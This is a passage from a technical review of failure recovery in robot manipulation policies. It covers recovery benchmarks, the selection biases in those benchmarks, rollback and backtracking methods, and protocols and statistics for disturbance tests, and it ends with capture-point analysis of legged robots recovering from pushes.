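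Practice can therefore remove a specific natural failure, at least when the policy already succeeds fairly often. But the shirt was in its awkward position before the run began, and nobody interfered mid-task. The experiments measured success and speed, so they can't show whether the robot learned to correct bad folds or to avoid making them.

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that speeds up precise tasks with only a few hours of practice data. The company followed it in April with π0.7, a general model that it says matches specialised ones on many dexterous tasks. A model could become faster and more general, yet still fail to recover when someone forces its gripper open.

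### Practice, corrections or wider experience?

Recovery could come from reinforcement learning itself, from human corrections, or simply from training data that cover more of the situations that arise after a mistake. Luo and colleagues came closest to separating the first two, in undisturbed trials:

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
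| Imitation, with corrections on the first two tasks | 29% | 41% | 46% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The robot didn't need corrections for flipping, but without them it never assembled the dashboard, even with about ten times as many demonstrations. On the two tasks where people could take over, it needed both corrections and reinforcement learning to succeed reliably.

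Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of SiLRI on the undisturbed bin task. Performance dropped sharply without reinforcement learning. Without the imitation term, the policy eventually did about as well as full SiLRI but took 13 minutes longer. This suggests that imitating people mainly speeds up learning, at least on an easy task.

The effect of wider experience is harder to isolate. HG-DAgger learns only from actions that people chose, while HIL-SERL also learns from everything the robot tried, including its failures. HIL-SERL's smaller drop in performance on the disturbed bin task could come from its learning method or from the extra situations in its data. Imitation can also benefit greatly from such data, as Gao and colleagues found when they added recovery runs to a diffusion policy's demonstrations.

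The most likely explanation is that robots learn to recover mainly by experiencing bad states and finding out which actions lead out of them. Reinforcement learning is a good way to collect and use this experience, and corrections make it possible on tasks where the robot would hardly ever succeed alone. It is not yet known whether imitation could do as well with the same data.

One experiment could largely settle this. Researchers would train eight policies for the same task, one for each combination of three choices: imitation or reinforcement learning, corrections or none, and objects that move or stay still during training. All eight would start with the same demonstrations and get the same amount of robot time. The imitation policies without corrections would copy only their own successful attempts. A ninth policy would learn by behaviour cloning from successful runs of the best reinforcement-learned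 policy, including runs in which that policy recovered from a mistake.

The researchers would then disturb all nine policies in the same way. If the ninth recovered as well as the policy it copied, the recorded experience would be enough to teach recovery, and reinforcement learning would be useful mainly for collecting that experience. With 50 undisturbed and 50 disturbed trials per policy, the test would take 900 runs, fewer than the 1,000 that Lei and colleagues ran without disturbances. All the policies would also need to receive the gripper's position in the same form, because that alone could determine whether they follow a moved object.

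## Benchmarks that start from a failed scene

Testers can also study recovery without disturbing a live run. They save the state of the robot and scene after a run has gone wrong, then have each policy try to finish the task from there. Every policy then starts from the same problem, even those that would rarely have got into it. Two large benchmarks from 2026, LIBERO-RECOVER and RoboRecover, work this way. Both use simulation because software can restore the same failed scene thousands of times. Policies that nearly always succeed from a normal start often fail on these benchmarks, but the absolute scores depend heavily on which failures the testers kept.

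### Failures from six models

To build LIBERO-RECOVER, Liu and colleagues ran six models, including π0.5, OpenVLA and GR00T, on 130 LIBERO tasks from the usual starting positions, without disturbing the runs. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, then marked when each failure began in the videos, to the nearest tenth of a second. Software used these times to retrieve the positions of the robot and objects from the simulator.

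The same model proposed a recovery level for each failure, from a simple retry (level 1) to clearing an obstruction (level 4). It also proposed the smallest correction that would let the task continue. Four experienced robot operators reviewed the labels and could change them. The researchers also trained models on recovery demonstrations and collected the failures these models still made. The finished benchmark has 2,178 scenarios.

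Each scenario gets ten trials. The software restores the saved state, shifts each loose object by up to 2 cm, and sets the gripper fully open in five trials and fully closed in the other five. The policy then has 520 control steps, or 26 seconds, to complete the original task. Because of these variations, a policy can't do well by handling only one exact arrangement, but the failures also become less natural. For example, a robot that was holding a bowl when the run went wrong may drop it before the trial begins.

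### Scores by recovery level

These are the success rates on LIBERO-100, the largest group of tasks:

| Model | Level 1: retry | Level 2: adapt | Level 3: restore object | Level 4: clear obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 39.4% | 20.6% | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 39.4% | 20.6% | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| π0-FAST | 24.5% | 10.8% | 16.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 14.3% | 20.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Wan2-Policy | 10.7% | 7.6% | 13.9% | 0.0% |
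| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 11.9% | 10.9% | 11.2% | 0.0% |

At level 4, no model cleared an obstruction and finished the task on LIBERO-100, and the best score on the other three groups was 12.4%. Across the first three levels, π0's success fell steadily, but GR00T did better at levels 2 and 3 than at level 1, and Wan2-Policy did best at level 3.

The first two rows are identical, which is very unlikely for two different models and may be an error in the published table. Liu and colleagues rebuilt and trained all six models in one software framework, which makes the comparison between them fairer. However, their π0 uses a different vision-language network from the π0 that Physical Intelligence released, so the released version could score differently.

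Part of the difficulty seems to arise before the failure is visible, perhaps because the gripper is already approaching at a bad angle. Averaged over the models, success on LIBERO-Object fell from 38.3% when starting before the failure to 5.0% when starting after it. On LIBERO-100, it fell from 26.2% to 0.3%. Even the rates from before the failure are well below those of GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT from normal starts, which range from 76% to 98% depending on the task group.

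### Shorter chunks and recovery training

In all four task groups, recovery became less likely as the number of actions per prediction rose from 4 to 32. At 20 actions a second, the robot goes 0.2 seconds without using a new image when it carries out four actions per prediction, and 1.6 seconds when it carries out 32. Fewer actions per prediction probably help because the robot can correct a grasp that is starting to miss, or respond when its own fingers push the object. The failed scene is still when a trial begins, so the robot isn't failing because it reacts late to an object that was already moving. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because Liu and colleagues describe the models as predicting eight actions at a time and don't explain how they carried out 32.

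They also tested whether recovery can be taught. Four people steered the simulated robot out of 413 failed scenes, which the researchers kept out of the test set, and recorded 3,184 successful recoveries. These recordings made up 40% of the frames in a new training mix. The figures below are averages over the four task groups:

| Model | Failed scenes, before → after training | Normal starts, before → after training |
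|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% → 21.2% | 86.5% → 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0% → 25.4% | 97.1% → 96.6% |

Liu and colleagues give OpenVLA-OFT's initial recovery rate as 20.8%, but the model's four published scores average 23.0%. Its gain was therefore probably about half as large as they report.

They conclude that recovery training hardly helps with failures in ordinary runs, but their test was unlikely to show otherwise. GR00T fails in 13.5% of ordinary runs, so recovering from three or four more of every hundred mistakes would add only about half a percentage point, close to the 0.7 points it gained. OpenVLA-OFT could have gained three points at most. A fairer test would use tasks that the models often fail from a normal start.

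### Rebuilding a failure by replay

RoboRecover, by Li and colleagues, contains 1,000 scenarios from LIBERO and 1,000 from RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Of each 1,000, 800 are for developing recovery methods and 200 are for testing.

The software recreates a failed scene by resetting the task and replaying the recorded actions up to the chosen point, rather than loading a saved state. The robot therefore reaches the scene through the same pushes and contacts as before. Small differences in a simulation can grow when objects touch, so the researchers compared replays with the original runs. To pass, the gripper and the objects had to be within 2 mm of their original positions, and the last five camera images had to match almost exactly. About 97% of the scenarios they checked passed.

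Three people chose the starting point by watching the whole run and marking the point from which it never recovered. This usually comes after the first odd movement but before the end of the run. The policy takes over there with a fresh history and the task's full step limit, since the replayed actions don't count towards it.

Starting each policy fresh from a failed scene makes the comparison between policies fairer, but it removes the queued actions and lost time that make recovery harder in a live run. The test therefore can't show whether the policy would have stopped following its old plan.

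| Policy on LIBERO | Normal start | Failed scene |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |

UnifoLM, from the Chinese robot maker Unitree, ranked first from a normal start but fourth from a failed scene. π0.5 trailed it by about five percentage points from a normal start and led it by 16 from a failed scene. With 200 scenarios, π0.5's true lead from a failed scene could plausibly be between 9 and 24 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance.

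### How the filter sets the average score

RoboRecover's filter kept only scenarios that four screening policies solved in 2 to 18 of 20 trials. On each platform, Li and colleagues then scored those four policies and two others. The filter saves computing time, because scenarios that every policy solves or every policy fails are little help in comparing policies. But it also pulls the average score towards the middle.

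Policies with very different overall recovery rates can get the same middling score on the filtered test. If the screening policies solve 500 of 1,000 failed scenes every time, fail 300 every time and solve the remaining 200 half of the time, their overall recovery rate is 60%. Filtering keeps only the last 200 scenes, where the rate is 50%. If the policies instead always solve 100 scenes and always fail 700, the overall rate is 20%, but the rate after filtering is still 50%.

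The four screening policies averaged 49% on the LIBERO test. π0.5's 64.4% therefore means that it did better than the others on scenes of intermediate difficulty, not that it recovers from about two-thirds of its failures.

The filter also distorts the gap between normal and failed starts, because the normal starts did not go through the same filter. On RoboTwin, π0.5's success rate fell only from 34.5% on normal starts to 32.6% on failed ones. This small drop is weak evidence that π0.5 recovers well, since it already failed most of the normal runs and the filter had removed the hardest failed scenes.

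Comparisons between policies are more reliable, because they all face the same scenes. But two policies on each platform took no part in the screening. The filter removes any scene that only those two can solve, which could penalise them, and any scene that only those two fail, which could favour them.

### Recovering from another policy's failure

All the RoboTwin scenarios are natural failures, and Li and colleagues recorded which of four policies caused each one. The column for other policies' failures below is a weighted average of their results:

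| Policy | Test scenarios it caused | Recovery from its own failures | Recovery from other policies' failures | Best other policy on its failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 24 | 17.8% | 54.2% | 58.1% (SmolVLA) |
| LingBot-VLA | 37 | 19.8% | 48.5% | 70.3% (LingBot-VA) |
| SmolVLA | 83 | 17.3% | 44.2% | 61.5% (Fast-WAM) |
| π0.5 | 56 | 15.2% | 39.4% | 67.3% (X-VLA) |

The scenarios come from runs that the source policy had already failed, which could explain why policies appear particularly bad at correcting their own mistakes. This kind of selection can produce such a pattern even if all the policies are equally good.

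Suppose six policies each have a 90% chance of recovering from any scene in one half of a set of failed scenes and a 10% chance in the other half, and the scenes each policy finds hard are unrelated to those the others find hard. Each policy recovers from 50% of scenes overall. Of the scenes that policy A has just failed, nine out of ten will be ones it finds hard, so if it tries again it will recover from 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% of them. The other five policies will still recover from 50% of those scenes. In the RoboTwin results, policies recovered from between 15% and 20% of their own failures, and the other five averaged between 45% and 57% on the same scenes.

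Comparing the source policy with the best of the other five widens the gap further, because luck helps decide which of the five scores highest. The same problem affects the study's 91.8% recovery rate, which comes from choosing the best of the six policies for each LIBERO scenario after the results were known. If six identical policies each had a 50% chance of recovering and made five attempts at every scenario, choosing the best result for each scenario would raise the average recovery rate to 77% by luck alone.

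Selection doesn't fully explain the results, though. If a scene that is hard for one policy were equally hard for the rest, the other policies would do as badly as the source policy. They do better, so many of the test scenes are hard mainly for the policy that got into them. The results don't show what share of all failures is like this, because the filter had already removed scenes that nearly every screening policy failed.

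The choice of source policies also affects the overall ranking. SmolVLA caused 83 of the 200 scenarios and scored 33.0% overall, 11 points lower than its score on other policies' failures. LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM, both world-action models, caused none of the scenarios, so their scores of 59.5% and 49.3% were not lowered in this way. Scoring each policy only on other policies' failures would make the ranking fairer.

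### Natural and injected failures

The LIBERO policies failed too rarely to supply enough varied scenarios, so only 42 of the 200 in the LIBERO test are natural failures. Another 127 come from runs in which software added random noise to the robot's movements for the first 150 steps. In the other 31, a person deliberately steered the robot into trouble, then completed the task to show that it was still possible. The source of the failures changes which policy looks best:

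| Policy | Natural (42) | Random noise (127) | Staged by a person (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 58.1% | 65.0% | 70.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 70.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |
| Fast-WAM | 67.1% | 52.8% | 41.3% |

π0.5 leads overall because of the injected failures, and it comes only fourth on the natural ones. But π0.5 itself had caused 12 of those 42. On the other 30, it recovered in 69% of trials and Cosmos-Policy in 62%. So few scenarios can't settle which is better at recovering from natural failures.

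*FailSafe* (2025) creates failures by shifting the robot's movement along one axis, turning its hand or making it skip an action. It argues that such simple errors cause many complicated failures, such as an object slipping because of a poor grasp. But if the software draws the errors evenly from a fixed range, mistakes that are rare in practice appear as often as common ones.

In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. They run policies without interference and measure their errors, such as how far the gripper was from the object when it closed. Software then draws new errors with similar frequencies, adds them to a successful run and simulates what happens. This method can generate unlimited new failures that resemble natural ones.

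Xiao and colleagues taught π0 to correct errors and tested it on five tasks. It succeeded in 44.4% of runs when the training errors were evenly distributed and 56.6% when they followed the pattern of natural failures, with the same number of demonstrations and the same range of errors. Their benchmark, FSR-Bench, tests policies on failures generated from natural errors. It counts a trial as a success once the robot has restored a workable scene, so its scores don't measure how often the robot would have finished the task.

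Testers can also count recoveries during complete, undisturbed runs. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which uses a small robot arm, π0.5 recovered from 30.8% of its failures and SmolVLA from 3.2%. These failures occur naturally, but each model faces a different mix of them, so the rates aren't directly comparable. ACT, an older behaviour-cloned policy, recovered in 2 of 31 cases, and 17 of those 31 cases came from a single packing task.

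### Starting 30 steps earlier

Li and colleagues also used RoboRecover to test ways of helping π0.5 on LIBERO:

| Method | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Start from the failed scene | 64.4% |
| Start 30 steps earlier | 74.0% |
| Start from the failed scene, and roll back 30 steps if a monitor detects trouble | 77.0% |
| Let a correction policy act for the first 30 steps | 71.2% |
| Let the correction policy act for 30 steps if the monitor detects trouble | 75.5% |

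Rolling back thirty steps, or about a second and a half, returns both the robot and the objects to where they were, so it undoes part of the failure. The gain of almost ten points shows that the last moments before the chosen point often made the scene harder, not that π0.5 became better at dealing with the failed scene.

The monitor is a vision-language model trained to flag every image from the start of the failed scene onwards. It checks each new image and can trigger one rollback per run. A perfectly trained monitor would have triggered at once, giving the same result as starting 30 steps earlier. Any extra benefit must come from runs in which it triggered late or not at all, which gave π0.5 a chance to recover by itself. The three-point difference between the two rollback methods could also be chance. Rolling back at random times would show whether the monitor's timing matters.

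The same two methods also raised X-VLA's recovery rate on RoboTwin, from 49.8% to 54.5% with an automatic rollback and to 59.0% with the monitor.

The correction policy instead leaves the failed scene as it is. It learned from successful recoveries by other policies in scenes where π0.5 usually failed. After 30 steps, π0.5 takes over again. This is closer to something a physical robot could do, and it achieved most of the gain that rolling back did.

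### Why a physical robot cannot rewind

A simulator can put every object back exactly where it was, while a physical robot can reverse its own movements but not their effects on objects. A cup it has knocked over stays on its side, and the arm may hit it again on the way back. If the robot retraces its path past the point where it picked something up, opening the gripper may drop the object somewhere new.

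In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) tested how much a robot gains from reversing only its own movements. A small network uses the VLA's internal activity to estimate the chance that the run will fail. If the estimate is high enough, the arm retraces its recent path, and the unchanged VLA tries again. The software records how far the arm moved rather than how far the VLA told it to move, because an arm that had been pressing against an obstacle would otherwise reverse a movement it never made.

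The arm returns only roughly to its earlier position, and the objects stay where they are. Even so, the method reduced failures by 19% to 48% on LIBERO-Long:

| Model | Without backtracking | With backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% |

Both versions had the same amount of time, so the gain doesn't come from longer runs. π0.5's improvement is the least certain, because it was only 0.7 points in the runs not used to choose the settings. All the tests were in simulation, but unlike a full rollback, the method doesn't rely on anything that only a simulator can do.

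Backtracking can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Landeg and Tambe express the change in the success rate as

change = cF − bS

where F and S are the shares of runs that fail and succeed without help, c is the share of failures that backtracking rescues, and b is the share of successes that it ruins. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 already succeeds in 99.2% of runs. Ruining just 1% of those would cost more than rescuing every failure would gain.

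Returning the robot to an earlier point in the task also doesn't teach the policy new skills. In Xiao and colleagues' simulations, returning to the end of the previous step raised π0's average success on three tasks from 39.7% to 45.7%. Training on corrections, together with a monitor that signaled when to use them, raised it to 64.0%.

On a physical robot, someone or something has to restore the scene. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set up failed scenes by hand for four tabletop tasks. A policy trained on 50 successful demonstrations per task completed 37.5% of runs from normal starts and none from the failed ones. To demonstrate a recovery on the robot, a person has to create a failure, check it, steer the robot through the correction and reset the equipment. Recording people making the corrections with their own hands was more than ten times as fast.

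*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a separate policy for repairing the scene. If a ring has caught on the tip of a peg, for example, this policy pushes it down. A vision-language model then compares the scene with images from the start of the run, and the robot retries the task only if the scene is workable. The objects don't have to be exactly where they began. Across four real-robot tasks, these repairs raised average success from 77.5% to 87.5%. The researchers still use simulation to develop new repairs, because causing failures on a real robot can damage objects and requires a person to keep resetting the scene.

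## Making a disturbance repeatable and the result countable

A simulator can start every policy from the same failed scene. In a live test, the tester has to recreate the disturbance in every run, and a small difference in timing or force can decide whether the robot recovers. A written protocol helps keep these differences small and shows other laboratories what the tester did.

### What a protocol has to fix

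The tester should settle six things before the first run:

- what triggers the disturbance
- how far and in which direction the object or arm moves
- whether the robot can still reach and see everything it needs afterwards
- how much time and how many attempts the robot has
- what counts as success
- who applies the disturbance, who judges the result, and whether they know which policy is running.

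The success rule needs care because people watching the same run can disagree about whether it succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over as it put it down. Two of the three researchers watching thought the robot had failed, and the third disagreed. They recommend writing a detailed rule in advance and having someone other than its author judge the runs.

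They also suggest signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that involve time. In one of their examples, which is close to a recovery rule, the right arm must pick up a spatula within 10 seconds of the left arm dropping it. Software can check such a rule automatically if it has reliable data on where the arms and the spatula are.

The time limit should start when the disturbance ends, because otherwise a late disturbance leaves less time to recover. The unit also matters, because the repair method in *Imagining Recovery* pauses for about ten seconds to plan, and a limit in seconds would include that pause while a limit in control steps might not.

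Someone who knows which policy is running may unintentionally push an object less far for the one they favour. The real-robot tests in *Imagining Recovery* ran each pair back to back, so that changes in lighting or calibration would affect both versions. The study doesn't mention hiding the version from the operator, but the operator moved the objects before any repair began and so could have done it without knowing which version was running. The pause for planning would then have revealed the repaired version, so a second person should judge the final scene.

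Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating between policies within a session, in an order hidden from the evaluator. Laboratory conditions can change a lot between sessions. One shirt-folding policy they tested succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions, but after they reorganised their laboratory, it failed all eight runs from the same positions. A rival policy tested only before the reorganisation would have looked far better than it was.

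### Choosing the trigger

The simplest way to trigger a disturbance is at a fixed time, but fast and slow policies will then be at different stages of the task. In the simulated pushing task in *Imagining Recovery*, the fastest clean run took 61 control steps with π0, 55 with π0.5 and 42 with GR00T. A disturbance at step 45 would come about three-quarters of the way through π0's fastest run, but after GR00T's had ended.

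*Back to the Familiar Future* applied each disturbance at the same time for every method. This is fair to UD-VLA with and without milestone selection, because both versions act alike until the disturbance. It may be less fair to the other policies, which could have reached a different stage of the task by then.

Tying the trigger to a phase of the task avoids this problem, but the tester has to calibrate it for each policy. Twenty clean runs for each of LIBERO-Long's ten tasks add up to 200 runs per policy before the first disturbance. In the pushing task, a trigger set at 55% of the fastest run's time falls at step 33 for π0 and step 23 for GR00T. Using the fastest run makes it unlikely that the robot will finish before the disturbance, but in a slower run the same step comes at an earlier stage of the task.

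An event can also trigger the disturbance. In the dropped-object test in *Imagining Recovery*, the carrying phase began once the object had risen 1 cm. On a real robot, the tester would need a sensor or camera to detect the rise.

A policy faces the disturbance only in runs where it lifts the object. If one policy lifts it in 48 of 50 runs and another in only 30, the weaker policy is disturbed only in the layouts it could handle, which are probably the easier ones. Testers should therefore report how many runs they started as well as how many they disturbed. Replacing unusable runs with new layouts can cause the same bias, unless every policy skips the same layouts.

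### Ways of applying a disturbance

A person can cheaply disturb a robot's task by hand in many ways, such as dragging a towel or taking a lid off a cup, but it is hard to repeat the disturbance exactly. In Zhang and colleagues' study of human takeovers, the times one operator chose for the same failure video differed by more than 3.3 seconds in 13% of cases. That operator had to judge when the robot needed help, which is harder than responding to a signal, so testers should time disturbances more consistently if the software beeps to cue them.

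The tester's hand also appears in the camera image and may disturb the policy even if the object doesn't move. A few control runs in which the tester reaches in without touching anything would show how much of the drop in success comes from the hand alone.

A scripted second device, such as a motorised slide or another robot arm, can repeat the speed, distance and timing of a push much more closely than a person can. A conveyor belt is a simple version. But building the device takes time, and a slide that moves a mug can't turn it upside down. The device adds an unfamiliar object to the camera image, so it should stay in place during runs without a disturbance. Even identical pushes can send a mug to slightly different places, so the tester still has to measure where it stops.

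Adding noise to the robot's actions needs no equipment, but it disturbs the scene only through the robot. If the software draws a new error at every step, the errors partly cancel out. A hundred errors of 0.5 cm along one line typically add up to about 5 cm if their directions are random, or 50 cm if they all point the same way. Morrison and colleagues avoided this by drawing one error per grasp attempt and keeping it throughout. At their highest setting, an open-loop gripper typically ended up about 2.5 cm off to the side after descending 17 cm. They point out that other laboratories can easily apply the same kind of error to a different robot.

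Editing the simulator's state moves an object by exactly the chosen distance, and software can repeat the same edit for every policy. But a real object can't move 12 cm without passing through the space between, and a policy that compares successive images may react to the jump itself.

An edit can also leave two objects overlapping. To prevent this, *Back to the Familiar Future* lifts an object slightly, when necessary, while laying it on its side. *Imagining Recovery* tries up to 64 directions until the moved object is clear of its neighbours and within reach. In a crowded scene, this favours moves towards open space, which are probably easier to recover from. *Imagining Recovery* also topples objects with a twisting force, which is more realistic than an edit but less uniform, and the researchers had to reduce it by eye for four light objects.

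Applying the disturbance by hand is good enough when the movement is large and measured and its exact timing matters little. A scripted device or a simulator is much better for comparing reaction times, because a half-second variation in the tester's timing could hide the difference between two policies.

### How much a count can show

A small number of runs is compatible with a wide range of true success rates. The 95% Wilson interval is a good way to estimate that range. For x successes in n runs, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, its ends are

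[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The simplest textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down when every run succeeds. For five successes in five runs, it gives a range from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval is more sensible:

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| 14 of 15 | 93% | 70–99% |
| 5 of 15 | 33% | 15–58% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
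| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |

So a policy that recovers five times in a row could still fail more than four times in ten. A more cautious "exact" method gives a lower bound of 48% for the recovery rate.

Fifteen runs can be enough to distinguish two methods when the gap between them is large. When Zhao and colleagues moved the bin, SiLRI closed it in 14 of 15 runs and HIL-SERL in five, and the confidence intervals for their success rates don't overlap. ConRFT closed it in seven, which gives an interval of 25–70%, so the same test can't distinguish ConRFT from HIL-SERL. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs.

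The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. When Morrison and colleagues moved piles of objects, eight of their 18 failed grasps came from two of the ten piles, where the objects had settled in awkward positions. Ninety-four grasps from ten piles therefore provide less information than 94 from separate piles, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Testers can allow for this by calculating a success rate for each pile and basing the interval on how much those rates vary.

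### Why matched runs save work

Suppose policies A and B each face 40 disturbances. A recovers in 28 runs and B in 20. If the runs are independent, two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

Now suppose both policies faced the same 40 cases, with the layout and disturbance matched in each case. Both recovered in 19 cases and both failed in 11, so these 30 cases don't show which policy is better. In the other ten, only A recovered in nine and only B recovered in one. Equally good policies would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. Without matching, the tester would need about 88 runs per policy instead of 40 to measure the gap as precisely.

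Matching helps because some cases are hard for every policy, and a hard case that both policies face doesn't favour either. If the two policies' results on the same case were unrelated, matching wouldn't help.

The shirt-folding tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues show how much the starting position can affect the result. Two policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had started more often from the easy positions, it would have looked much better without being any more capable.

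On a real robot, software can replay the same knock to the arm, but a person can't move an object exactly the same way twice. The rearrangement test in *Imagining Recovery* paired runs that had the same objects and roughly the same layout. Rough matching still helps, as long as the remaining differences don't consistently favour one policy.

### What current guidance covers

The guidance from Kress-Gazit and colleagues covers success criteria, matched starting conditions, blind comparisons, statistics and descriptions of failures. It doesn't specify any mid-task disturbances, and neither do the protocols of two newer robot-testing networks.

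*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) set up a network of seven universities that ran 612 comparisons. In each one, the evaluator chooses a task and runs two unnamed policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. Laboratories can use different tasks because the policies are compared within each pair. The same design could work for disturbances, as long as both policies in a pair face the same one.

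The scoring would have to change, however. Atreya and colleagues ask evaluators to score the furthest progress a policy made, so the policy keeps credit for a step even if that step is later undone. The milestone tracker in *RoboCasa-Shift* does the same.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effort: 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites in September and October 2026. The project employs up to 30 full-time operators and has pledged 10,000 hours of free testing to academic partners. In its open-ended track, the two policies being compared get the same robot, instruction, objects, starting layout and time limit. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its runs in any task category, so disturbing those runs would reveal little about recovery.

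The project's other track looks more suitable. It has 20 predefined tasks, and each policy trains on 100 demonstrations per task and then gets 25 trials. π0.5 succeeded in 96–100% of trials on four of the five tasks for a two-armed robot. These scores leave plenty of room for a disturbance to lower success, and they could serve as a baseline if testers repeated some undisturbed runs in the same session.

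### The case against a single standard test

A standard set of disturbances would make results easier to compare, but developers could train for it. If every test moved the target 12 cm just before the grasp, a policy could learn to handle that movement and still fail when the object rolled away or fell over. The same doubt applies to the milestone selector in *Back to the Familiar Future*, which was trained on the kinds of disturbance it later faced in simulation. Testers could publish some disturbances for development and keep others hidden, changing the hidden ones periodically.

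Whether a disturbance is fair also depends on the task. A 1 cm nudge may leave a mug safely between the open fingers but put a USB port completely out of line with its connector. GG-CNN's 10 cm minimum shift might not take an object out of a larger gripper's reach. Some disturbances, such as tipping an object over, can't be applied to a towel.

A single task suite also would not give a ranking that holds elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues compared the rankings of five policies across four robots, each with its own tasks. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

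These objections apply to a fixed list of pushes and drops, but not to shared rules for choosing and reporting them. A rule could require the movement to be large enough to spoil the current plan but small enough to keep the task feasible, and let the tester choose the distance. Results from different laboratories still wouldn't form a single ranking, but readers could tell how each policy had been disturbed, and other researchers could repeat the test.

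### A reporting template

The entries below are for an invented test in which a robot puts a cup on a saucer and then fetches a spoon:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Success rule | At the end, the cup stands upright on the saucer with the spoon beside it |
| Disturbance | A person takes the cup off the saucer and stands it on the table |
| Size and direction | 15 cm from the saucer, in a direction that software picks; measured distances 14–16 cm |
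| Trigger | Gripper comes within 10 cm of the spoon; software gives a beep |
| Feasibility | Cup stays in reach and in view; an operator completed the task from ten of the positions by remote control |
| Limits | 60 seconds after the hand leaves; no limit on attempts |
| People and order | Tester and judge don't know the policy; software mixes the order of policies and of clean and disturbed runs |
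| Training | No disturbances of this kind in the training data |
| Clean runs | 46 of 50 succeeded (81–97%) |
| Disturbed runs | 50 started, 48 reached the trigger, 30 of those succeeded (48–75%) |
| Matched results for the 48 layouts | Both succeeded 29, clean only 16, disturbed only 1, neither 2 |
| Failures after the disturbance | 11 never returned to the cup, 4 dropped it, 3 ended in a safety stop |

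## Push-recovery tests of legged robots

A push to a legged robot is easier to describe exactly than the movement of a cup. Most pushes can be described by size, direction, point of contact and phase of the gait (where each foot is in its step). Size is measured as impulse, which is force multiplied by time, in newton-seconds (N·s), so 300 N for 0.1 seconds and 60 N for 0.5 seconds are both 30 N·s. Results are also easy to count because the robot usually either falls or stays on its feet. A simple model predicts roughly which pushes a robot can withstand.

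### The capture point

Pratt, Carff and colleagues (2006), in *Capture Point*, define a capture point as a place on the ground where a robot can put its foot to bring itself to a complete stop. They calculate it with the linear inverted pendulum model, which treats the robot as a single mass on a weightless leg that changes length to keep the mass at a constant height.

Let x be the horizontal distance from the foot to the mass, and v the mass's velocity. The leg has to support the robot's weight, mg, and can push only along its own length, so it also pushes the mass sideways with a force of mgx/z. Dividing by m gives

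acceleration = (g/z)x

The further the mass is from the foot, the faster it accelerates away. As long as the foot stays in place, the following quantity is constant:

E = ½v² − (g/2z)x²

If the mass comes to rest directly above the foot, x and v are both zero at the end, so E must have been zero all along. For a mass moving towards the foot, this means that the foot has to be v√(z/g) ahead of it:

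capture point = position of the centre of mass + v√(z/g)

A 30 N·s push adds 30/60 = 0.5 m/s to a 60 kg robot's velocity. If the centre of mass is 0.9 m high, √(z/g) is about 0.30 seconds, so the capture point moves about 15 cm. The robot can stop without stepping if its toes reach 20 cm ahead of its centre of mass, but has to step if they reach only 12 cm. If the capture point is beyond its leg's reach, it needs at least two steps to avoid falling.

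### Ankles, hips and steps

The mildest of the three main responses to a push, in both people and robots, is to press down with the toes or heel, using the ankle. This moves the centre of pressure, the point where the ground's upward force effectively acts. *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion* (Koolen, 2011) shows that the capture point always moves directly away from the centre of pressure, and moves faster the further apart they are. While the capture point is still under the foot, the robot can move the centre of pressure beyond it and drive the capture point back. Once the capture point has passed the toes, the ankle can only slow it down.

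In the hip response, the robot swings its upper body forward, which makes the ground push it backwards and slows a forward fall. Pratt and colleagues added a flywheel to the pendulum to represent this rotation. In one simulation, a push gave a robot with a 25 kg body a speed of 0.2 m/s, which moved the capture point about 6 cm. The robot's feet were single points, so it couldn't use its ankles to recover, but it avoided taking a step by lunging for about 0.3 seconds. A lunge can absorb only a limited push because the body can turn only so far.

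After a larger push, the robot has to step, and the capture point keeps moving while the foot is in the air. Suppose the 60 kg robot's centre of mass starts directly above its ankle, its toes reach 12 cm further forward, and a step takes 0.4 seconds. If the pressure stays under the ankle, the capture point will be 57 cm ahead of the ankle when the foot lands. If the robot presses on its toes, the capture point will be only 24 cm ahead, so the robot still has to step, but not nearly as far.

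### Mapping the survivable pushes

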